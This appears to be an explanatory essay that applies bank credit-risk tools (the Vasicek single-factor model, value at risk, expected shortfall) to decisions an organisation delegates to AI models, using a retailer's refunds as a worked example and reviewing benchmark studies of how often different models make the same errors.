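# Portfolio risk measures for decisions delegated to AI

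## What it means to treat delegated decisions like a loan book

Banks and insurers use portfolio risk measures to describe how much a large collection of loans, policies or investments could lose as a whole, rather than how much any one item could lose. A few recent papers apply these measures to the collection of decisions that an organisation delegates to an AI model.

Suppose a retailer lets a model decide a million refund requests a month, at 20 dollars each, and the model wrongly pays one request in 200. No single mistake matters much, since it costs 20 dollars and the retailer can ask for the money back. Together, the 5,000 mistakes cost 100,000 dollars a month, which the retailer can plan for. If the mistakes were independent of one another, the total would stay within about 5,000 dollars of that average in nearly every month. Then the vendor ships an update that misreads the return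 deadline for sale items, and the model pays out on 300,000 requests that came in too late. If nobody notices for a month, the retailer loses 6 million dollars, even though each mistake is still small and correctable.

Real firms have had losses like this within days rather than months. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, lists 31 public loss events, including the faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost 460 million dollars in erroneous automated trades. No AI agent was involved, but agents now do similar work. Kalinich (2025), a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, told a US Senate committee that they were already executing financial transactions with minimal human oversight.

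### How a bank looks at its loans

A bank with 10,000 loans of 10,000 dollars each knows that some borrowers will not repay, but not which ones. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) explains how international capital rules deal with this. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, the amount outstanding at default (the exposure), and the share of the exposure lost after recoveries such as the sale of collateral. The expected loss is the product of the three. With a default probability of 1%, an exposure of 100 million dollars and 40% of it lost after recovery, the expected loss is 400,000 dollars a year. The bank treats this as a cost of doing business and covers it through interest and provisions.

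Losses vary from year to year, and a bank holds capital for the few years when they go far above the average. It does not hold enough to survive losing every loan at once, because that is so unlikely that the money would do more good elsewhere. Under the Basel rules, capital is instead based on a level that losses should exceed in only one year out of a thousand.

A loan book's bad years come from risks that borrowers share, and this part of the comparison carries over to AI. When a bank holds many small loans, the borrowers' individual misfortunes tend to cancel out, and only risks that affect many borrowers together, such as a slump in an industry or a region, still move the total. Holding many small loans therefore doesn't protect the bank in a recession.

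Under the Basel formula, the capital required for a loan doesn't depend on what else the bank holds, because taking the rest of the portfolio into account would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The Committee therefore calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to address concentrated lending separately. Even in banking, adding up risk item by item works only if someone also checks how the items are related.

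### The same columns for refunds

The refund decisions fit the bank's columns quite well.

| Loan book | Refund decisions | The retailer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The most the retailer could lose if every decision in the month were wrong | 20 million dollars |
| Probability of default | Error rate | 0.5% in an ordinary month |
| Loss after recovery | Loss per error, less what the retailer gets back | 20 dollars at most |
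| Expected loss | Error rate × loss per error × number of decisions | 100,000 dollars in an ordinary month |
| Recession | A faulty update or another shared cause | 30% of decisions wrong |
| Capital | A cash reserve, along with the means to stop or reverse decisions | For the retailer to set |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works out this translation in the most detail. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. For a single AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as moving money), they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach. Recovery lowers the severity. The share recovered equals the chance of detecting the error in time multiplied by the chance of repairing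 it once detected. If the retailer spots half of its wrong refunds in time and gets the money back on two-fifths of those, it recovers 20%, and its average loss per error falls from 20 dollars to 16.

The calculation also includes human review. Between the failure and the resulting loss, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds the chance that a failure causes harm, given how much of the process runs without a person. A clerk who stops four out of five wrong refunds before payment would cut the retailer's ordinary monthly loss from 100,000 dollars to 20,000.

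The comparison with a loan book is weak in two places. The first is that multiplying the average of each factor to estimate expected loss is safe only if the factors do not rise together. In delegated decisions they often will, because whatever raises the error rate may also disable the check that would have caught the errors. Nagaraj and Lee simulated customer-service agents under occasional attack, where each attack made harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the blast radius wider. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the factor of two does not predict the size of the error in real deployments, but one should expect the method to underestimate losses when the factors rise together.

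The loan-book comparison is also strained when it comes to capital. A reserve works when losses come in one unit, a dollar held can offset a dollar lost anywhere, and money can make up for the loss. Wrong refunds meet all three conditions, but a leak of customer records meets none, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention helps with irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. A firm that holds large payments for a day before releasing them could reasonably dispute that assumption. Still, the loan-book view applies most literally to frequent, cheap, reversible decisions with a price in money, and more loosely to other decisions.

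### The terms, with the retailer's numbers

A *decision class* is a group of delegated decisions of one type that share a model, instructions and data. The million refunds form one class. If the retailer also lets the same model approve 100 supplier payments a month, each for 50,000 dollars, those payments form another.

A *stakes rating* grades a type of decision by how much harm one wrong decision could do and how far the organisation could undo it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a refund might get a 1 and a supplier payment a 4. Yet the refund class has an exposure of 20 million dollars a month, while supplier payments have an exposure of 5 million. This mismatch is the reason to consider portfolio measures when choosing which decisions to hand to AI first.

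A *common factor* is a shared cause that changes the error rate of many decisions at once, as the update did when it raised the refund error rate from 0.5% to 30%. Supplier payments could go wrong in the same month because they run on the same *base model*, the trained model on which an organisation builds its AI systems. The usual formula for loan losses expresses the strength of the common factor's effect as a single number, the latent correlation.

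A thousand months of refunds can illustrate the two measures of *tail loss*, which is the loss in rare bad periods. The retailer loses $100,000 in 980 of those months, $1 million in 15 and $6 million in 5, so its expected loss is $143,000 a month. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that the retailer will not exceed with a stated probability. At 99% it is $1 million, because only 5 of the thousand months are worse. *Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1% of months. Five of those 10 months have losses of $6 million and five have losses of $1 million, so the expected shortfall is $3.5 million.

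Value at risk and expected shortfall can differ widely. If the 5 worst months cost 12 million dollars each, the value at risk would stay at 1 million while the expected shortfall would rise to 6.5 million. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, with no safeguards in place, the 99% value at risk was about 17,000 dollars per session and the expected shortfall about 166,000, because a few irreversible transfers caused losses beyond the 99% cutoff, and value at risk doesn't reflect the size of those losses.

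A *concentration limit* caps the exposure that can depend on one source of failure. With a cap of 10 million dollars a month per base model, the retailer would have to let staff or another base model handle half of its refunds.

A *stress scenario* is a bad event that an analyst specifies in order to calculate its effect on the total loss. For example, if an update pushes the error rate to 30% and the retailer takes ten days to notice, the loss for that month is about 2.1 million dollars. A *reverse stress test* starts with a loss and looks for events that would produce it. If the retailer could not tolerate losing 5 million dollars in a month, the test would show that the same faulty update could cause that loss by running undetected for about 25 days. Nagaraj and Lee especially emphasize reverse stress tests because, they argue, nobody can list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance.

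### Three ways for decisions to fail together

The faulty update is a *shared cause*. The 300,000 decisions went wrong because they all depended on it, and none of them influenced another. A shared cause can be hard to notice when decisions appear to be made in different ways. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and another agent acts as chief investment officer. If all of them run on one base model, the paper warns, correlated errors can turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". It adds that this danger is reduced in that system because the methods themselves are ordinary deterministic calculations, which do not inherit the model's mistakes. The shared weakness is in the layer where the models judge the results. An organisation therefore has to ask which step of a decision depends on the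 model before it counts the whole exposure as one bet.

Decisions can also fail together when *one failure causes others*, even if nothing hits the agents at the same moment. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records that a batch of kettles is defective. The purchasing agent reads the record and cancels the next order, and the customer-service agent tells buyers to return their kettles, which brings in more refund requests. How far the failures spread depends on how many further failures each one causes on average. If each bad record reaches four other agents and each accepts it with probability 0.2, a failure causes 0.8 others on average, and the chain dies out after an average of five failures, counting the original. If the probability is 0.3, each failure causes 1.2 others on average, and the chain can run through a large part of the *fleet*, the set of agents working for one organisation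 or market. Nagaraj and Lee place the threshold between chains that die out and chains that can keep growing at exactly one further failure per failure.

Errors that spread between agents and errors that share a cause make each other worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a common base model, training heritage or prompt among the conditions that enable both cascading failures and false consensus. An agent that checks another's work is little use if it has the same blind spot. Agents may also copy each other. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that if agents defer to each other more under stress, their errors move together even when every agent runs on a different base model and has independent faults, so buying from several vendors does not help with this problem.

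Another source of loss is *the attacker who repeats a working method*. If somebody discovers that a certain sentence in a complaint makes the model pay out 20 dollars, using it 50,000 times is worth a million dollars. The retailer can at least try to estimate the frequency of accidents from past records. The frequency of an attack depends on what it would earn, and last year's error log can't include a sentence that nobody had found yet. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish the two by what triggers the event. If its timing is unrelated to how the organisation has arranged its systems, the mathematics of shared causes applies unchanged. If somebody chooses the time and target with that arrangement in view, putting more decisions on one model raises the attacker's potential gain by more than it raises the cost of the attack. They accept that good defences can make the attack unprofitable up to some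 size of fleet.

The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. Moving half of the refunds to a second base model would roughly halve the loss from a bad update, provided the second model does not share the fault. The split would help much less if the second model worked from the first one's records, and an attacker would try the same sentence on both models.

### A proposal, and what it has to deliver

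Treating delegated decisions as a loan book is a proposal assembled from recent work, not an established practice. Bank supervisors already apply the general idea to models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes assessing model risk both individually and in aggregate as sound practice, and lists reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as a source of aggregate risk. But the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance in April 2026 as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The agencies plan to request information on banks' use of such systems.

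Insurers are in a similar position. Chubb tells its customers that AI errors "replicate across transactions" and that losses may become more correlated as a result. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's view that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses that existing approaches struggle to model. The admission that these losses are hard to model deserves more credence than the warnings about risk, because insurance companies have less interest in making it.

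Existing research covers parts of this approach. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) defines value at risk and expected shortfall for chains of AI agents and gives an algorithm that looks for the chain with the smallest tail loss. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) cites the loan-portfolio papers that also underlie the Basel formula. The Delegation Risk Framework, an online proposal, sets a monthly risk budget. In its example, a component that deploys code uses 1,100 dollars of a 2,000-dollar budget. The framework adds up each component's expected loss, so the total is the same whether the components fail in different months or all in the same month. Nagaraj and Lee give the broadest treatment, but they say that none of their numbers comes from a real deployment and that estimating them is the main unsolved problem.

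The retailer needs four things from this approach: an estimate of how strongly errors are correlated, both within a class and between classes; a tail loss in money over a stated period; limits on how much may depend on one source of failure; and scenarios for events missing from the records. A bad correlation estimate makes the tail loss unreliable, along with any limit derived from it. Scenarios need fewer inputs. The ten-day calculation above used only the number of decisions, their value, an assumed error rate and a guess at how long the fault would go unnoticed.

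## Theory: how correlation turns small errors into a large loss

To estimate a tail loss, the retailer needs a rule that turns an average error rate and a latent correlation into the loss of a very bad month. Banks have such a rule for loans. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) derives it for a large pool of equal loans, and *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) works out when a regulator may use it to set capital loan by loan. The algebra doesn't depend on the items being loans, so it works equally well for refund decisions.

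### A hidden score and a threshold

Gordy explains the basic idea with a borrower who defaults with probability 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. If recessions and expansions each occur a quarter of the time, the average default probability is 1.1%. A bank that knows only this average doesn't know how high the probability would be in a recession. Vasicek's model replaces the three states with a continuous scale from very good to very bad.

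For AI decisions the construction goes as follows. Give each decision a hidden score X, where a low score means trouble. Nobody observes the score, and its only purpose is to let errors depend on each other in a controlled way. It has two parts:

X = √ρ · Y + √(1−ρ) · Z

Y is the common factor, which takes one value for all decisions in the month and represents the condition of the model, its instructions and its data. Z is specific to each decision and represents things like an oddly worded complaint or an unreadable receipt. Y and all the Zs are independent standard normal variables, meaning each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the variance of X at ρ + (1−ρ) = 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ, which is called the latent correlation.

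A decision is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An average error rate of p requires a threshold of Φ⁻¹(p), which is −2.33 for p = 1%.

Now suppose we know Y for this month. A decision is then wrong if its own Z is low enough to pull the score under the threshold, and rearranging the equation for X gives the probability of that:

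error rate given Y = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1−ρ) )

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, the error rate is 0.46% in a typical month (Y = 0), 1.8% when Y = −1 and 5.5% when Y = −2.

Once Y is known, the remaining errors are independent. In a class of a million decisions, the share that goes wrong will therefore be almost exactly the rate above, for the same reason that a million coin tosses give almost exactly half heads. The only thing left to vary from month to month is Y. So the error rate that the retailer exceeds with probability 1−q is the rate in the month when Y equals −Φ⁻¹(q), and substituting this gives the formula that banks use:

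worst error rate at confidence q = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(q)) / √(1−ρ) )

For q = 99.9%, Φ⁻¹(q) is 3.090. With ρ = 0.2 the numerator is −2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090 = −0.944. Dividing by 0.894 gives −1.056, and Φ(−1.056) is 14.6%.

The table applies the formula to a million refunds of $20 each, with an error rate that averages 1% across good and bad months.

| Latent correlation | Error rate in the median month | Worst error rate at 99.9% | Loss at that rate |
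|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | $0.2 million |
| 0.05 | 0.85% | 4.7% | $0.9 million |
| 0.2 | 0.46% | 14.6% | $2.9 million |
| 0.6 | 0.012% | 54% | $10.8 million |

The expected loss is 200,000 dollars a month in every row. With a latent correlation of 0.6, half of all months have fewer than about 120 wrong refunds in a million, but one month in a thousand has more than 500,000. Someone comparing two systems on a year of ordinary logs would probably prefer the one in the bottom row, because its median is lower.

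A normal distribution can greatly understate the tail of portfolio losses, even though the model is built from normal variables. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives the example of loans with a 1% default probability and a latent correlation of 0.4. To cover losses with 99.9% probability, the lender needs capital of 11 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 if losses were normally distributed.

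### Why a million decisions are no safer than ten thousand

Handing more decisions to the same model does not lower the worst error rate, because n, the number of decisions, appears nowhere in the formula. Van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, shows where n went. He writes the variance of the error rate in a class of n decisions as a sum:

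variance = p(1−p)/n + (1 − 1/n) · V

Here V is the variance caused by the common factor alone. The first term is the variance from ordinary luck, which shrinks as n grows, while the second term approaches V. For a million refunds with ρ = 0.2, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, while the common factor gives 1.55.

This result doesn't depend on the bell curve, but it does require that no single item dominates the portfolio. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) restates Gordy's general version, in which the percentage loss of a very large portfolio converges to its expected value given the common factor, so all the remaining risk comes from that factor.

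In a class of only a few hundred decisions, chance in the individual outcomes still adds some variation to the total loss. Wilson (1998) describes a portfolio of 250 equal and independent loans, each with a 1% default probability, whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.63% of the portfolio. If those loans had a latent correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be 1.67%, not much above the 1.55% for an unlimited number of such loans. So even with 250 loans, the common factor accounts for most of the variation.

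The retailer's supplier payments are a harder case because there are only 100 a month, at 50,000 dollars each. Suppose 1% go wrong on average. If the errors were independent, in 99.9% of months no more than 5 payments would go wrong, and the large-class formula, which gives 1, would be far too low. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the 99.9% limit is 16 payments, or 800,000 dollars, and the formula gives 14.6, which is fairly close. Ignoring class size is therefore a serious mistake mainly when correlation is weak. Van der Burgt checked his corrections against 500,000 simulated outcomes per portfolio and concludes that they matter only below about 100 loans.

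Emmer and Tasche derive an adjustment for small portfolios in *Calculating credit risk capital charges with the one-factor model*. With p = 1%, ρ = 0.2 and q = 99.9%, it adds about 1.6/n to the worst error rate in a class of n decisions. That is about 1.6 extra wrong decisions, whether the class has 100 decisions or 100,000.

When decisions differ in size, the formula should use the equivalent number of equal decisions instead of the actual count. This equivalent number is the square of the total exposure divided by the sum of the squared exposures. If one of the 100 supplier payments were as large as the other 99 combined, the class would behave like about 4 equal payments. The formula would then be close to useless, and the retailer would do better to assess the large payment separately.

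### Latent correlation and error correlation

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between hidden scores. A retailer can see in its records only whether each refund was wrong, and the correlation between those yes-or-no outcomes is much smaller.

We can use Van der Burgt's figures to convert a latent correlation into the correlation between the defaults themselves. The Basel formula assigns a latent correlation of 0.193 to a corporate loan with a 1% default probability (p). Two such loans both default with probability 0.0326%, against 0.01% if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 0.0226%, by p(1−p), which is 0.99%, gives a default correlation of 0.023. The same steps give just under 0.08 for Vasicek's example, which has a latent correlation of 0.4.

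An analyst who measured a correlation of 0.023 in an error log and used it as ρ in the formula would get a worst error rate of 3.0% instead of the correct 14.0%.

The conversion also depends on how often errors happen. A latent correlation of 0.2 produces an error correlation of 0.024 when 1% of decisions are wrong, but about 0.1 when 20% are. Researchers usually measure how often AI models fail together on tests hard enough to produce many failures. To apply the error correlations from these tests to refunds, where errors are rare, one first has to convert them to latent correlations at the test's own error rate, and then assume that the latent correlation is the same for hard questions and easy refunds.

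A correlation of 0.024 has a negligible effect across two refunds but a decisive one across a million, because every pair shares it. The variance of the monthly error rate is as large as it would be for about 41 independent refunds (1 divided by 0.024), so the retailer has far less diversification than the size of the class suggests.

### Why expected shortfall is the better measure of the tail

Value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond its cutoff, and it has another defect that matters more when deciding how to spread decisions across models.

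Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions in 1999 that a sensible risk measure should satisfy, and called measures that meet all of them *coherent*. As Nagaraj and Lee restate them:

- *Monotonicity*: if one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of 100 dollars raises the risk by 100 dollars.
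- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- *Subadditivity*: the risk of two portfolios together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall meets all four, while value at risk can violate subadditivity. Suppose the retailer delegates both refunds and discount vouchers, and each class has a 0.8% chance per month of a fault that costs 1 million dollars, and otherwise loses nothing. Each class then has a monthly value at risk of zero at the 99% level, because the chance of its fault is below 1%.

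If the two classes run on separate base models with independent faults, at least one of them fails in 1.6% of months, so their joint value at risk is 1 million dollars. If they run on one base model whose fault affects both, the retailer loses 2 million dollars in 0.8% of months, and their joint value at risk is zero. A manager told to minimise value at risk would therefore run both classes on the same base model.

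Expected shortfall correctly ranks a shared model as riskier than separate models. Each class alone has an expected shortfall of 800,000 dollars (0.8% × 1 million, divided by 1%). Together, the classes have an expected shortfall of about 1.01 million dollars on separate models and 1.6 million on a shared one.

The choice between value at risk and expected shortfall matters less if losses follow the single-factor model, where the tail is smooth. For refunds with ρ = 0.2, the 99.9% value at risk is an error rate of 14.6% and the expected shortfall is about 18%. The two measures diverge when the danger is a rare fault that either happens or does not, which seems a more natural description of a faulty update.

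Some of these conditions are doubtful for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity because doubling the number of delegated decisions can more than double the risk once reviewers have more alarms than they can handle. They also reject translation invariance when the protection is review and rollback instead of money, since an extra hour of review doesn't remove a fixed amount of harm. They keep subadditivity but point out that it guarantees little, because if all agents fail together, the joint risk equals the sum of the separate risks and spreading decisions among the agents doesn't lower the measured risk.

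### When the factors worsen together

So far each error has cost 20 dollars. In practice the cost of an error varies too, and often in the same direction as the error rate. This causes trouble for the product that Nagaraj and Lee use in place of a bank's expected loss:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step carries a risk h, the probability over T steps is 1 − (1−h)^T. With h = 0.1%, the probability is 2.0% for 20 steps and 3.9% for 40. Nagaraj and Lee say that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the probability, but their formula gives slightly less than double. Blast radius has to include access that the agent holds but doesn't normally use, because a fault or an attack may activate it. Banks similarly allow for undrawn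 credit lines, since customers in trouble tend to draw on them.

Multiplying separate averages can give a figure far below the true loss. Suppose that in 95% of months the refund agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, the retailer recovers half of each wrong payment, and each payment is for one 20-dollar item. In the other 5% of months, a fault raises the error rate to 10%, prevents any recovery, and makes the agent refund whole orders at 60 dollars each. On average, the error rate is 0.975%, the unrecovered share is 52.5% and the payment is 22 dollars. Their product is 11 cents per decision, or about 113,000 dollars a month at a million decisions a month. The true average is 35 cents per decision, or 347,500 dollars a month, because the high error rate, failed recovery and large payments occur in the same months.

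Bankers use the term *wrong-way risk* for an exposure that is largest when the other side is least able to pay. Gordy describes a related problem in property lending. When many building projects fail at once, collateral values are likely to be low too, so the bank recovers less on each loan in the years when it has the most defaults.

Multiplying gives the right average if each term is conditional on the ones before it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, expresses expected loss this way, as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability of harm given that failure, and the average severity given both. In the refund example, the retailer should average the loss over wrong refunds instead of over months. A wrong refund costs 35.64 dollars on average, since just over half of wrong refunds happen in the bad months. Multiplying this by the 0.975%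 chance of a wrong refund gives the correct 35 cents.

But this corrects only the average. In a faulty month the retailer loses 6 million dollars, about 17 times the corrected monthly average. To estimate the tail correctly, the analyst has to model faulty months as a state in which all three terms change together, as Nagaraj and Lee do in their simulations.

### The common-shock theorem

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version of the single-factor result that does not need a bell curve. They consider a fleet of K agents. Each agent's harm consists of its own independent part, with average μ, and a shock of size M that hits the whole fleet with probability s. The shock may affect some agents more than others, but its average effect per agent is M. Let τ be the confidence level, such as 99%, and suppose the shock is no more likely than the tail, so s is at most 1−τ. The theorem states that as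 K grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M · s/(1−τ) + μ

The expected harm per agent is only M · s + μ, and adding agents never closes the gap between this and the expected shortfall per agent. Without a common shock, the expected shortfall per agent approaches μ as the number of agents grows.

As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out to μ, so the total is μ in ordinary periods and M + μ when the shock hits. The worst 1−τ of periods includes every shock, so the average over that tail is μ + M·s/(1−τ), where s/(1−τ) is the share of the tail that the shocks occupy.

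Suppose 100 agents each handle 10,000 refunds a month. Each agent's own mistakes cost 1,000 dollars a month on average. A fault in the base model has a 0.5% chance of occurring each month and costs every agent another 60,000 dollars. The expected harm is 1,300 dollars per agent. The fault accounts for half of the worst 1% of months, so the 99% expected shortfall per agent approaches 60,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 = 31,000 dollars, and adding more copies of the same agent would not bring it below that.

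The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption that one shock reaches every agent, so it isn't evidence about whether real fleets have such shocks. But it does show that an organisation could reduce the risk of a large loss by making the shock rarer or smaller, or by reducing the share of agents it reaches.

Expected shortfall can fail to show the benefit of the last option, moving half of the agents to a second base model with its own independent 0.5% fault. Each fault then does half the damage, but there are twice as many of them. The expected shortfall at 99% is still 31,000 dollars, because both kinds of fault fit inside the worst 1% of months and the measure averages over all of those months. At 99.9%, it falls from 61,000 dollars to about 31,750. Diversification never increases expected shortfall, but may not reduce it if the confidence level is too low for the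 event in question. An organisation that is concerned about faults rarer than one month in a hundred should therefore calculate expected shortfall at more than one level.

Agents that react to each other raise the floor. Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent's harm increases by a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. This divides the whole expression by 1−λ, so a λ of one half would double the $31,000 to $62,000. This assumes that λ is the same in calm and stressed periods.

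### What the theory assumes

The single-factor formula assumes that one common factor causes all the correlation. A retailer's refunds and supplier payments might share a base model but use different data, so a bad model update would affect both, while a bad data feed would affect only one. Gordy calls the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" even for banks. He keeps it because he can prove that, for value at risk, a capital charge based only on an item's own characteristics adds up correctly only when there is a single factor and no item is a large share of the total. He finds a simple correction for large items but none for additional factors. The same logic applies to any scheme that grades types of decision one at a time and adds up the grades.

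How much this matters depends on the portfolio. Van der Burgt simulated loans in four rating grades that were only partly correlated. Adding up the Basel charges overstated the capital needed for 300 loans by 4%, because the total didn't account for diversification between grades. For 40 loans, the total was 27% too low, mainly because the portfolio was small. Vasicek found that his formula fitted the tail reasonably well for a simulated bank portfolio of 479 loans of very different sizes, driven by fourteen factors. But he chose the formula's parameters to fit the simulated losses, which an organisation can't do without a loss distribution.

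The assumption that the factor follows a normal distribution is harder to defend for AI decisions, because an AI system can be steady for years and then break, and a single correlation cannot describe that pattern. The thousand months of refunds in the previous section have a 99.9% value at risk of 6 million dollars, which the formula reproduces with a latent correlation of about 0.44. With the same correlation, however, the formula puts the median month at about 10,000 dollars instead of 100,000, and the 99% value at risk at 2.3 million instead of 1 million.

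The formula also treats p and ρ as constants. A 99.9% month should come once in 83 years, and no organisation will run the same model with the same instructions for nearly that long. An attacker who finds a weakness changes both p and ρ at once. For loans, regulators avoid part of the estimation problem by prescribing the latent correlation, which for corporate loans is between 0.12 and 0.24, depending on the default probability. Nobody has prescribed a correlation for refunds, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.6, the range in the table, increases the worst error rate from 4.7% to 54%.

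The average error rate is also hard to estimate from a short record. If the latent correlation were 0.6, most short records would show an error rate far below the true average of 1%, because nearly all the errors happen in months that the record is unlikely to include. The retailer would then underestimate both p and ρ, and would see nothing in its own logs to suggest that either estimate was too low.

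## Benchmark experiments: how often different models make the same mistake

The retailer can't learn its latent correlation from its own short record, so it might borrow a published figure. Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Researchers give many models the same questions and count how often the models fail on the same ones. The retailer could use these counts to estimate how many of the first model's wrong refunds a second model would catch.

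### Picking the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Helm questions have three wrong options, so random picking would produce agreement a third of the time, but average agreement was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, chance agreement would be 12.7%, and the average was 42.3%.

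More accurate models agreed more often on their shared errors. In the Helm regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of these errors, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer adds 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture adds 7.6, and one standard deviation more accuracy in both models adds about 5. A buyer who wants a second opinion will probably choose another good model from another vendor, but that model's accuracy makes its errors less independent of the first model's. Part of the accuracy effect could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models that all give the right answer would then all be marked wrong.

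Agreement can be higher still in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always pick it.

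Shared errors also distort audits. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. Similarly, a retailer that estimates its error rate by having a second model review old refunds would miss the errors both models make.

The same paper simulates a job market in which 20 firms each pick a model at random to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. This comparison overstates the harm, because some applicants don't suit the job and 20 competent recruiters working separately would also reject them.

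For refunds, the retailer needs to know how often both models are wrong, not how often their wrong answers agree. A refund decision has two possible outcomes, so two models that are both wrong have always made the same mistake.

### From yes-or-no votes to a latent correlation

Li and Hai measured how often different models make the same mistake in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They gave 28 models four screening tasks in which the model must approve or reject an item: a claim with a piece of evidence, a solution to a maths problem, a short program, and an answer to a question that tempts people into a misconception. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 44% of the programs had a planted bug. Each model voted four times on each of 1,557 items, once with output randomness turned off and three times with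 it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

To estimate a latent correlation from votes, Li and Hai assumed the hidden-score model of the previous section, except that the two scores now belong to two models judging the same item. Suppose two models each wrongly approve 40 of 200 faulty items. The 20% error rate puts each model's threshold at −0.84, so the latent correlation can be worked out from the number of errors the two models share. Independent models would share 8 on average, and models with a latent correlation of 1 would share all 40. If they share 20, the latent correlation is about 0.6. Statisticians call this the tetrachoric correlation. Li and Hai calculated it separately for items that deserved approval and items that deserved rejection, because models may err together more often in one direction than in the other.

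Among the 20 open-weight models, pairs from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The middle 90% of pairs had correlations between about 0.24 and 0.85.

A second study agrees closely with this result, although the error correlation it reports appears to contradict it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The models were wrong about 32% of the time, and at that rate an error correlation of 0.391 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59.

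Kohli converts the result into a number of independent votes by dividing the number of models, n, by 1 + (n − 1) times their average correlation. The nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, but the comparison favours them because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged other models' answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

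The evidence is less clear on whether models from the same family fail together more often than models from different families. Li and Hai found a lower correlation within families (0.48) than across them (0.60), and no clear difference after allowing for capability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a family effect of 0.19 on one dataset. Kim and colleagues found that a common developer matters, but they measured which wrong answer the models chose. Shared training may affect that choice more than it affects whether a model fails at all. I would not pay much extra for a second vendor on this evidence alone.

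### What 0.6 would mean for a second check

Suppose the retailer pays a refund only if two models approve it, each model wrongly approves 1% of the requests that it should refuse, and their latent correlation is 0.6. The second model would then repeat about 19% of the first one's wrong approvals and catch the rest. If the models were independent, it would repeat only 1%. Over the range of correlations that Li and Hai observed, it would repeat between about 4% and 45%. So a second model can be well worth having even when the latent correlation is high, though it reduces wrong approvals by much less than the factor of 100 that independent models would achieve.

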